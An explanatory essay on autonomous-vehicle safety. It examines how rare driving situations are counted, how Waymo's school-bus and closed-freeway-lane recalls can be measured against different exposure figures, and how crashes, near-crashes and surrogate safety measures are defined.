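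The exponent 0.28 is not universal either. Epoch AI's replication attempt, *Chinchilla scaling*, disputes the fitted values. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula often fits significantly worse than alternatives. In its experiments with two-layer language models, the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, while the exponent for model size changed steadily with the entropy, or unpredictability, of the dataset. None of these exponents comes from driving data, so there is no reason to assume they hold for driving.

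### Is the shape inessential after all?

The penalty in Liu and Feng's theorem depends on the total probability of critical events, not on the number of different situations that contribute to it. Koopman's two fleets have the same total probability, so the penalty is the same for both.

The number of kinds does matter for finding and repairing faults, because the more kinds share the total, the less often each one appears. The 100,000-kind fleet has a thousand times as many kinds, each a thousand times rarer, so it needs a thousand times as many miles to find the same share of them. If its engineers trained a network on everything the fleet recorded, and noise were the bottleneck, Mobileye's condition would require a million times as much data, because it depends on the square of *p*.

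Even here, the problem can arise without a heavy tail. All the kinds in each of Koopman's fleets are equally common, so both distributions are flat. Koopman seems to have been cautious about the term, since his next slide is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The shape of the distribution matters because it determines how the total is divided among kinds, and a flat distribution over enough kinds is as bad as a long tail.

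A vehicle could also avoid the problem if one response were safe in many unfamiliar situations. In his 2026 essay, Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down instead of driving between them, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. He had presumably never practiced for that scene. If a vehicle could reliably recognize that something was odd, and slowing down was safe, it could handle thousands of kinds of situations as if they were one. But slowing down is not always safe, for example when there is a mattress on a busy freeway.

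### Can anyone list the rare situations?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write in *Driving The Long Tail* that the tail "is huge, but it is enumerable" with the right semantic tools. Koopman thinks that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that companies have learned "there are too many edge cases to catch them all".

Mobileye's case rests on Meteor, a tool that searches millions of hours of driving recordings that a vision-language model has described in text. Meteor starts with a failure and proposes a cause in words. In Mobileye's example, the model under test has trouble recognizing people unless it can see a head, torso and legs. Meteor then searches for similar scenes with phrases such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood". If the model does significantly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the scenes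 for use in training. When it runs out of suitable recordings, it generates video of further variations.

This could reduce *K* considerably. A repair for partly hidden people would cover pedestrians behind car hoods, railings and bulky coats, which would be separate entries in a list of objects. But the post's evidence consists of examples, including an airplane on the road and passengers spilling out of a bus. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report how many classes Meteor has found, how often its repairs work, or how failure rates changed.

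Meteor also begins with failures on the training set, so it has nothing to work from when a kind of situation is absent from the recordings. A generator can vary such a situation only after somebody has named it. At 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours. If Mobileye's recordings total less than that, they would contain under 1% of the 100,000 kinds of situation in Koopman's fleet.

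"Enumerable" could mean only that each failure can be named once it turns up, which doesn't show that the list will ever be nearly complete. Mathematicians call the whole numbers enumerable even though there are infinitely many of them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail*, on the same company blog, describes driving as an environment with "effectively infinite variation". This is compatible with the "enumerable" claim if a short list of classes covers the endless variations, but Mobileye would need to demonstrate that. One sign would be that new classes became scarcer as the company searched more recordings.

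Koopman offers no count either. His evidence is examples, many of them local to Pittsburgh, such as chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and students rushing across a busy road from the bus just before class. These examples show that driving depends on local knowledge, but not how many separate fixes that would require. He adds that the world keeps changing, so new kinds of situations would appear even if a list were once complete. His strongest evidence is that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still rely on remote assistants, but this is indirect, because they could need assistants for common situations too. Koopman has also had a tool to promote, Hologram, which his 2018 slides present as "a scalable way to test & train on Edge Cases".

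Koopman does not think safety requires a complete list of edge cases. He writes that companies need to catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Mobileye could be right that engineers can name any failure they find, even if Koopman is right that too many dangerous ones will remain unfound. The school-bus failures are a separate problem, because everyone could name that situation and retraining reportedly still didn't fix it.

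### Do newer models handle kinds they have never seen?

If a model can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, engineers don't need to list that situation. A reasoning model, usually built on a language model, works through a problem in steps before it answers. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A system that infers a child may follow can slow down before any child is visible. The same inference might cover a hoop or a runaway scooter, so one piece of knowledge could replace many separate fixes.

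The example illustrates what reasoning could do and is not a test result. Yu and colleagues write that current systems "consistently falter in long-tail scenarios". They also identify an unresolved conflict between the slow deliberation of language models and vehicle control, which has to respond within milliseconds. The car could pass the ball before the model makes the correct inference about the child.

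World models predict how a scene will develop, often in response to the vehicle's own actions, and engineers can use them to create rare scenes for training. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) write that these models can still fail to generalize across domains, and that their predictions can drift or hallucinate over long periods. They also warn that more realistic video does not necessarily make driving safer once the vehicle's actions affect what happens next. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but bets that it won't be enough.

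These are experts' judgments, and they don't establish how often a current model fails in a kind of situation that is new to it. The work-zone tests by Ghosh and colleagues, in which purely learned planners did badly, come closer to measuring this. But those planners were not reasoning models, and work zones are only one category of situation.

A more direct test would remove whole kinds of situation from a model's training data, then compare its failure rates on the removed and remaining kinds. This is harder for models built on language models, because their training data includes much of the internet. That data may well include Urmson's account of a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, even if no driving recording in it shows such a scene.

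## Rare compared with what?

Koopman's fleets were imaginary, so he could state how many kinds of surprise they faced and how often each one came up. Before anyone can call an event rare for a real fleet, somebody has to choose a unit of exposure, the roads and hours to include, the period, and a way of grouping events into kinds. They also have to decide whether "rare" refers to the road or to the data that trained the vehicle. An event that is rare under one set of choices can be routine under another. In November 2026, Waymo and its California regulator described the same incidents in nearly opposite terms.

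### A person, a fleet and a country

Suppose drivers see a ladder fall off the truck ahead once every 10 million miles on average. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would see this about once every 770 years. Over 60 years of driving, only about one in thirteen such drivers would see it even once.

A robotaxi fleet encounters it far more often. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. At that pace, the fleet would encounter the event every five weeks, or about ten times a year.

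The fleet has grown since. NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 vehicles at the time, while Waymo listed 3,067 for the same autumn in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By November 2026 the number was 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each vehicle still drives as far per week, the fleet now covers between 2.9 and 4.5 million miles a week and would encounter the event every two to three and a half weeks. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so the event happens roughly 800 times a day nationwide.

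The rate per mile is the same in all three cases. But a fleet's vehicles run largely the same software, so a fault in it can matter on any mile that any of them drives. A person who would handle the falling ladder badly will probably never encounter one, while a fleet whose software has the same weakness would encounter another within the month.

### Miles, encounters, hours and dates

The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled the previous year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles fell. Residents of a busy street may care more about the number of crashes, while a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver may care more about the rate.

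Miles are a poor unit for measuring events that can happen only in certain situations. A vehicle can illegally pass a stopped school bus only if it encounters one. If one fleet drove on suburban streets at 8 a.m. and another on freeways at midnight, the difference in their violations per mile would mostly reflect where and when they drove. Violations per stopped bus encountered would be a fairer comparison.

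The choice of hours has a similar effect. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). On five weekdays, those hours make up about a quarter of the week. If a fleet drove evenly around the clock and met stopped school buses only during those hours, its encounter rate in them would be about four times the weekly average.

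Crash rates relative to human drivers also vary by city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. An average over several cities therefore depends on how much of the driving took place in each.

The period matters because software changes. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after one media report, and inferred that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo had accumulated so many miles, a total that passed 100 million in July 2025. In its recall report that December, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. If Waymo is right, almost all of those miles were driven on software without this fault, and the relevant exposure was a few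 weeks of driving. NHTSA's inference may still have been correct, because Waymo wrote that its engineers were analyzing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that some vehicles had passed buses before, for other reasons.

### Turning one common situation into a thousand rare ones

Suppose a vehicle meets an object in its lane once per 1,000 miles. One engineer counts "object in lane" as a single kind of situation. Another distinguishes 100 types of object, such as mattresses, ladders and strips of tire, and 10 states of light and weather, such as dry daylight and rain at night. If all the combinations are equally likely, she has 1,000 kinds, and each comes up once per million miles:

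1/1,000 per mile ÷ (100 × 10) = 1/1,000,000 per mile.

The vehicle still meets an object every 1,000 miles. Even if the two engineers agree that the tail starts at one encounter per 100,000 miles, he will count none of these encounters as part of it and she will count all of them.

Real combinations are not equally likely. If strips of tire in dry daylight made up half of all encounters, that kind would come up once per 2,000 miles, and the other 999 would average about one per two million. Half of her encounters would then be in the tail. She could move the strips of tire there too by splitting them by size and position. She would have no basis in the data for stopping, because every encounter is unique when described in enough detail.

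Dividing "object in lane" into finer categories creates more kinds and makes each one rarer, but the total rate stays the same. A statement that the tail contains thousands of situations therefore means little without the list of categories behind it. Engineers could define a kind as everything that one repair fixes, but they learn what a repair fixes only after making it, and the answer may differ between vehicles. Another option is to group situations by the response they require. This would put mattresses and ladders together, because a car must avoid both, and leave out a plastic bag that it can drive over.

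One of Waymo's November recalls, numbered 26E087 and concerning people directing traffic by hand, shows how a fairly common situation becomes rare as details are added. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said the recall followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which is jeering in tone but more detailed, dates the crash to 8 May. It says that the car stopped for the officer, passing traffic blocked its view of him, and the car then rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) may describe the same collision. The crash in that report happened in Austin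 the same month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that officers directing traffic are "not all that uncommon". Suppose a fleet meets one every 5,000 miles, traffic hides the officer in one out of 20 encounters, and in one out of 50 of those, another vehicle is about to emerge unseen. All three then coincide once per five million miles. If a crash followed, a company could call it a one-in-five-million-mile event and a critic could call it a failure to obey a traffic officer, and both descriptions would be true. Waymo named its recall after the broader category, "intersections with manual traffic control", and had finished updating its vehicles by 6 November.

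### Eleven entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway construction zones by driving between cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

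Waymo's vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers reports that the documents for recall 26E086 list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three vehicles drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, as quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

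Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, paraphrased the company as saying that the recall arose from "unusual circumstances". Waymo also said that nobody was hurt and no vehicle collided with anything. Across its wider record, it claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

Whether eleven entries is a lot depends on the denominator. The table's estimate for all miles uses the range for weekly driving given above. The last three amounts are guesses that only illustrate the arithmetic.

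| Denominator, 1 October to 9 November | Amount | Eleven entries come to |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 40 | One every 3.6 days |
| Vehicles under the recall | 4,488 | One per 408 vehicles |
| All miles | 17 to 26 million (estimate) | One per 1.5 to 2.3 million miles |
| Freeway miles | 1.7 to 2.6 million (guess: a tenth of all miles) | One per 150,000 to 230,000 miles |
| Freeway trips | 200,000 (guess) | One per 18,000 trips |
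| Closures met | 1,000 (guess) | One closure in 91 |

"Recurring" fairly describes something that happens every three or four days, and "unusual" may fairly describe something that happens once in over a million miles. But total miles are the wrong denominator here. Potter notes that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, and a car on a surface street in one of the other ten can't enter a closed freeway lane. The California State Assembly counts 61.5 million Waymo miles in the state since 2023, which would be an even worse denominator because many of those miles predate the freeway service.

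For someone working behind the cones, the most useful figure is the share of closures Waymo vehicles enter out of those they meet. If the fleet met only 100 closures in those 40 days, it entered about one in nine. This figure can also mislead. As part of the spring recall, Waymo improved its methods for keeping cars away from closures that road agencies had planned. If the cars now meet mostly unplanned closures, which are harder, the share they enter could rise even as the total number of entries falls, so a regulator would want both numbers.

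In the report on the spring recall, Waymo gave the number of vehicles but not how many freeway miles or trips they had driven, or how many closures they had encountered. It may have published such figures elsewhere or given them to regulators. The recall form asks for the percentage of vehicles with the defect, and Waymo entered 100%, which means only that all of them ran the faulty software. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate even a crude crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

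The numerator is also open to dispute. The thirteen entries in spring took place on only three days, seven of them on a single day, so they could be counted as thirteen events or as three. Several cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so their entries are not independent. Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events". The increase in autumn may partly reflect more driving, since Waymo had expanded its service area in August across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026).

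Waymo's crash comparisons don't resolve the disagreement, because a vehicle that enters a closed lane without crashing doesn't add to the number of crashes. Koopman noticed the same mismatch in the school-bus case. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes Waymo's reply to a television station that had asked about a violation. Waymo said that its vehicles have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The crash figures are still relevant to whether the vehicles are safer overall, which can't be determined from the number of closed-lane entries either.

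Whether an event is rare also depends on whose experience is considered, as the Interstate 280 incident shows. Highway patrol officers in California create a "traffic break" by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back from debris or an accident. Hogan writes that he had never heard of one when he moved to the state, but that anyone who drives its freeways for long enough will experience one. Traffic breaks are therefore familiar to California's drivers as a group, even though they are new to someone who has just moved there. Neither fact establishes how rare they were in Waymo's training data. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

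### A common encounter and a rarer failure

After a Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus in September 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Tech Brew, as mentioned earlier, did not class Waymo's school-bus trouble that way. They may disagree partly because they have different events in mind. Meeting a school bus is common, but it is much rarer for a Waymo vehicle to wrongly drive past a stopped one.

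In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave a rough public indication of the number in January 2026, when he said the company's vehicles safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as quoted by Education Week (2026).

That is enough for a crude estimate. In the December 2025 recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000 a week, there was one citation for every 1,200 to 5,500 encounters, and about one per 1.2 million miles. The estimate could be too low because some violations, including the first known one on 22 September, brought no citation. Peña's "encounters" may also include buses that were moving or had no lights flashing,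 in which case the failure rate at stopped buses was higher.

Other counts differ because they cover a different population or period. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports an average of 1.5 Waymo violations a week in Austin as of 20 November, and a 20th citation from the city's school district on 1 December. Waymo's count of 12 includes only citations it attributed to one fault, in which the car stopped or slowed for the bus, wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

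An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Someone grouping events by outcome would count this with the earlier violations, but someone grouping them by cause would count it separately and see no reason to expect the December software repair to have prevented it.

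Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Of the six vehicles that passed that same bus while it was stopped, five were ordinary passenger cars. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers also make up the vast majority of traffic, so these counts can't show who is more likely to stop. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated software was better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Its Safety Board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report includes neither those rates nor Waymo's.

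On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the known incidents had occurred after Waymo finished it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Judging either statement requires an exposure figure. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the repaired software for about a year, so most incidents could fall in the second period even if the rate had dropped by half, though that would still be a poor result for a repair meant to end the problem. Waymo's months without citations include the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

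### When the frequencies themselves change

Even a careful count goes out of date when a company expands to new cities, because the mix of roads and weather its fleet drives in changes. In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its vehicles drove into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its vehicles might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

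Suppose a vehicle meets a flooded lane once per 10 million miles in dry cities and once per 500,000 miles in wet ones. If a fleet that had driven only in dry cities moved 30% of its miles to wet ones, its average would rise from one flooded lane per 10 million miles to about one per 1.5 million, even though the weather in each city stayed the same.

New kinds of vehicles change what a car commonly meets within a city. Rental e-scooters went from absent to common in many American downtowns within a few years in the late 2010s. An average over those years would overstate how often a car met one at the start and understate it at the end. Training data recorded before the scooters arrived would contain almost none, even if the car now passes several on every trip.

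Automated vehicles can also change how people around them behave. David Ettehad, a Los Angeles driver, said he keeps his distance from Waymo's cars because "you never know how software is going to react" (FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). If many other drivers did the same, Waymo's vehicles would meet fewer tailgaters than human drivers do on the same roads. In the January school-bus incident, the car behind the Waymo vehicle also passed the bus, though the NTSB doesn't say whether its driver was following the robotaxi's example.

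Some situations arise only because of how the automated vehicle behaved. On Interstate 280, a highway patrol officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Recordings of careful human drivers would rarely show this maneuver, since officers seldom need it when drivers have already slowed down.

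## What makes a driving event safety-critical?

The incident on Interstate 280 involved no collision and no injuries. Whether it was safety-critical depends on the criterion. Engineers usually use the term for an event that causes harm or comes close to it, but in practice people mix four criteria. Suppose a vehicle drives past a stopped school bus:

- harm: the vehicle hits a child;
- near harm: a child jumps back just in time;
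- possible harm: children are standing on the sidewalk, and one of them might have stepped out;
- a broken rule: the bus is empty and the road is clear, but passing is still illegal.

The vehicle makes the same mistake in all four cases, and only the surroundings differ. Counting harm instead of broken rules would reduce the total from four to one.

### What counts as a crash?

Naturalistic driving studies use in-car cameras and sensors to record people's ordinary driving. The best-known early one, the 100-Car Study, covered 241 drivers and about two million miles. According to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005), the researchers counted any physical contact as a crash, even a bump against a curb or parking block. They found 82 crashes, or one per 24,000 miles. Only 15 of these were reported to the police, or one per 133,000 miles.

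SHRP 2, a larger study with about 3,400 drivers, also counted minor contacts. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a dataset derived from it, contains 1,340 crashes, including 581 "low-risk tire strikes" and only 76 crashes in the most severe category.

The US reporting rules for automated vehicles set a higher threshold. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was engaged during it or in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report it if somebody dies or goes to a hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

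Companies include less serious ADS crashes in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. They must therefore report a crash in which a robotaxi backs into a pole and does $50 of damage, but not one in which another car bumps the robotaxi at a red light, causing $800 of damage and no injuries. Under the order, a robotaxi also counts as involved if its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars, even if it touches neither.

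The order does not require companies to report near misses. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form, and wrote in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that requiring such reports would increase the burden on companies. Companies need not report that a vehicle entered a closed lane if it didn't collide with anything, although NHTSA can still investigate the entry as a possible defect.

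*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that engineering standards also differ on what counts as harm. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, counts only injury to people. UL 4600 counts any substantial loss, including damage to property and injury to animals, so a car killing a dog would count under UL 4600 but not under ISO 26262.

### How near is a near-crash?

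*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) defines a near-crash as any circumstance that requires a rapid evasive maneuver, by the driver in the study or anyone else involved, to avoid a crash. "Rapid" means that the steering, braking or acceleration approaches the vehicle's limits. The 100-Car Study recorded 761 near-crashes, or one per 2,600 miles, and 8,295 "incidents", which required a milder maneuver and happened once per 240 miles.

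Under these definitions, an event with contact is a crash, and one without contact is a near-crash only if someone takes evasive action. If a child runs across the road just ahead of a car and neither the child nor the driver notices the other, nobody takes evasive action. The event is therefore not a near-crash, although a half-second difference in timing could have made it a fatal crash. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) adds that near-crashes are difficult to rate because there is no impact to measure.

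The search method also affects which safety-critical events researchers find. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, ran a dozen algorithms on 5.5 million trip files to flag possible events, which trained analysts then reviewed. The algorithm that looked for hard braking produced the highest share of valid events. A near miss in which nobody braked or swerved would be much easier to overlook.

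The table shows how far the choice of definition and search method changes the ratio of near-crashes to crashes.

| Source | What counts as a crash | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Any contact | 761 | 82 | 9 |
| Virginia Tech | Police-reported only | 761 | 15 | 51 |
| Hankey and colleagues | Any contact | 2,705 | 1,549 | 1.7 |
| *SynSHRP2* | Any contact | 5,191 | 1,340 | 3.9 |
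| *SynSHRP2* | All but low-risk tire strikes | 5,191 | 759 | 6.8 |
| *SynSHRP2* | Most severe only | 5,191 | 76 | 68 |

No single ratio can convert a count of near misses into a count of crashes. The third and fourth rows both come from SHRP 2, so they presumably differ because the two teams selected different events. In Liu's simulated tests, near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes.

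ISO (2018) published a standard vocabulary for coding safety-critical events, based on the one from SHRP 2, so that researchers could compare their results. A shared vocabulary helps make labels consistent, but two teams that search their recordings differently will still find different events.

### Measuring closeness in seconds and braking

With a surrogate safety measure, researchers can calculate how close two road users came to colliding instead of judging it from video. Three are common:

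- Time to collision, the seconds until impact if neither road user changes speed or course, is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing.
- Post-encroachment time is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.
- Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent a collision. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, it equals *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is the closing speed and *d* is the gap.

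Suppose a car is 20 meters behind a slower one and closing at 10 meters per second. The time to collision is 20/10 = 2.0 seconds. A team would record this as a critical event if its threshold were 2.5 seconds, but not if it were 1.5 seconds. The driver can avoid the collision by braking at only 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², roughly a quarter to a third of the maximum for good tires on a dry road. If the driver brakes at once, the event isn't a near-crash by Guo and colleagues' definition, because the maneuver stays well within the vehicle's limits.

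The same time to collision can also describe very different situations.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed now | Braking needed after a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.6 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

A driver could handle the first case by easing off the accelerator. In the last case, after a one-second delay, the car would need about as much braking as a dry road allows, or more.

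Each measure misses some dangerous events. A car following five meters behind a truck at the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, but it will probably hit the truck if the truck brakes hard. Post-encroachment time works well for crossing paths. It is one second if a car passes over a spot one second after a pedestrian leaves it. But if the car brakes violently and waits for the pedestrian to cross, the time may be several seconds, which makes the event look mild.

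The glossary in the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) gives minimum time to collision and change in speed on impact as examples of measures of an event's actual severity. These don't form one scale, because time to collision reaches zero in every collision, whether it leaves a scratch or kills someone, and a near miss has no impact.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

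Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing each driver's crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car data. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes, or between about 14% and 33% allowing for sampling error. At 23% each, five more near-crashes would correspond to nearly three times as many expected crashes.

This association comes from a single recording period and is not a forecast of later crashes. People who drive more also tend to have more of both, which could explain part of the result unless the model adjusted for miles driven.

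The circumstances were similar too. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and near-crashes had 2.14. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied significantly with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition, so a near-crash doesn't represent the same number of crashes on every road.

When Guo and colleagues added near-crashes to their analysis of crashes, their risk estimates became more precise, but every risk factor they assessed appeared less dangerous than it did when they used crashes alone. They conclude that near-crashes help identify risk factors in studies with few crashes, but that the resulting risk estimates are probably too low. That seems fair for minor crashes, but the data provide little evidence about fatal ones, because two million miles of human driving would produce about 0.02 fatal crashes on average.

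The clearest difference between crashes and near-crashes was how often drivers reacted, which they did in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this gap comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues don't treat the driver's reaction as a risk factor, so they argue that the gap doesn't undermine the use of near-crashes.

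### Do human measures work for an automated vehicle?

One of the main things a tester wants to know about an ADS is whether the vehicle reacts. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the vehicle won't brake or swerve. It will either hit the pedestrian or drive past by luck, and the lucky pass won't count as a near-crash unless the pedestrian jumps clear. An ADS with a serious perception fault could therefore have few near-crashes before its first bad crash.

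A search algorithm can also flag events that are not safety-critical. If an ADS brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, an algorithm that looks for hard braking would flag the event, even though there was nothing to avoid. Analysts could reject such events after watching the video, but a team that relied on the algorithm alone would count them.

Some of the coding rules assume a human driver. In the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015), a driver's reaction starts with the first look of alarm or surprise, or with the first body movement that shows awareness. For an ADS, researchers would have to find the equivalent moment in the software's logs, and they might disagree about whether the reaction starts when the software detects an object, predicts a conflict or begins to brake.

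Time-to-collision thresholds have a similar problem if researchers chose them to suit human reaction times. A vehicle that responds within 0.2 seconds may have enough time to react at a time to collision that would alarm a person. But a short time to collision still leaves little room for other people's mistakes, so the measure still has some use when software is driving.

There is little direct evidence on whether near-crashes predict the crashes of driverless vehicles. Sheldon reports a naturalistic study of Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. It recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and how much of the automation was active. The study can't establish whether near-crashes are predictive, because it recorded so few crashes and a person was still responsible for the driving.

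NHTSA has not settled on a measure either. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on ADS performance, in which the agency would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

### Danger without a near miss

A robotaxi parked across the entrance to a fire station isn't closing on anything, so its time to collision is infinite. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured anyone, but each could have delayed help. A robotaxi may even stop in the way as a precaution because it can't handle the scene safely.

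NHTSA treats driverless vehicles' interference with first responders as a safety problem. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency described "a clear pattern" of such interference. The criterion here is possible harm, which no crash count would capture.

Broken traffic rules are easier to identify. Koopman and Widen cite the recall of a driving automation system whose manufacturer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The recall shows that a regulator can treat illegal behavior as a safety defect even if it has not caused a crash.

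Traffic rules are an imperfect guide to danger, though. A car may be driving safely when it crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down truck, and it may be driving unsafely when it passes a group of children at the speed limit.

### Critical for which system?

Researchers who design tests usually speak of critical scenarios rather than safety-critical events, because they want to describe a danger before anything has happened. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers on how to find such scenarios. They define a critical scenario as one that causes a potential risk of harm and needs explicit consideration and possibly mitigation. Their terminology draws on several standards, including drafts from the ISO series that contains ISO 34501, a vocabulary for test scenarios.

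Almost all traffic carries some risk of harm, so this definition depends heavily on the judgment of the person applying it. In 2021, Shuo Feng and colleagues proposed a more quantitative approach that combines how often a vehicle encounters a scenario with how difficult the required maneuver is.

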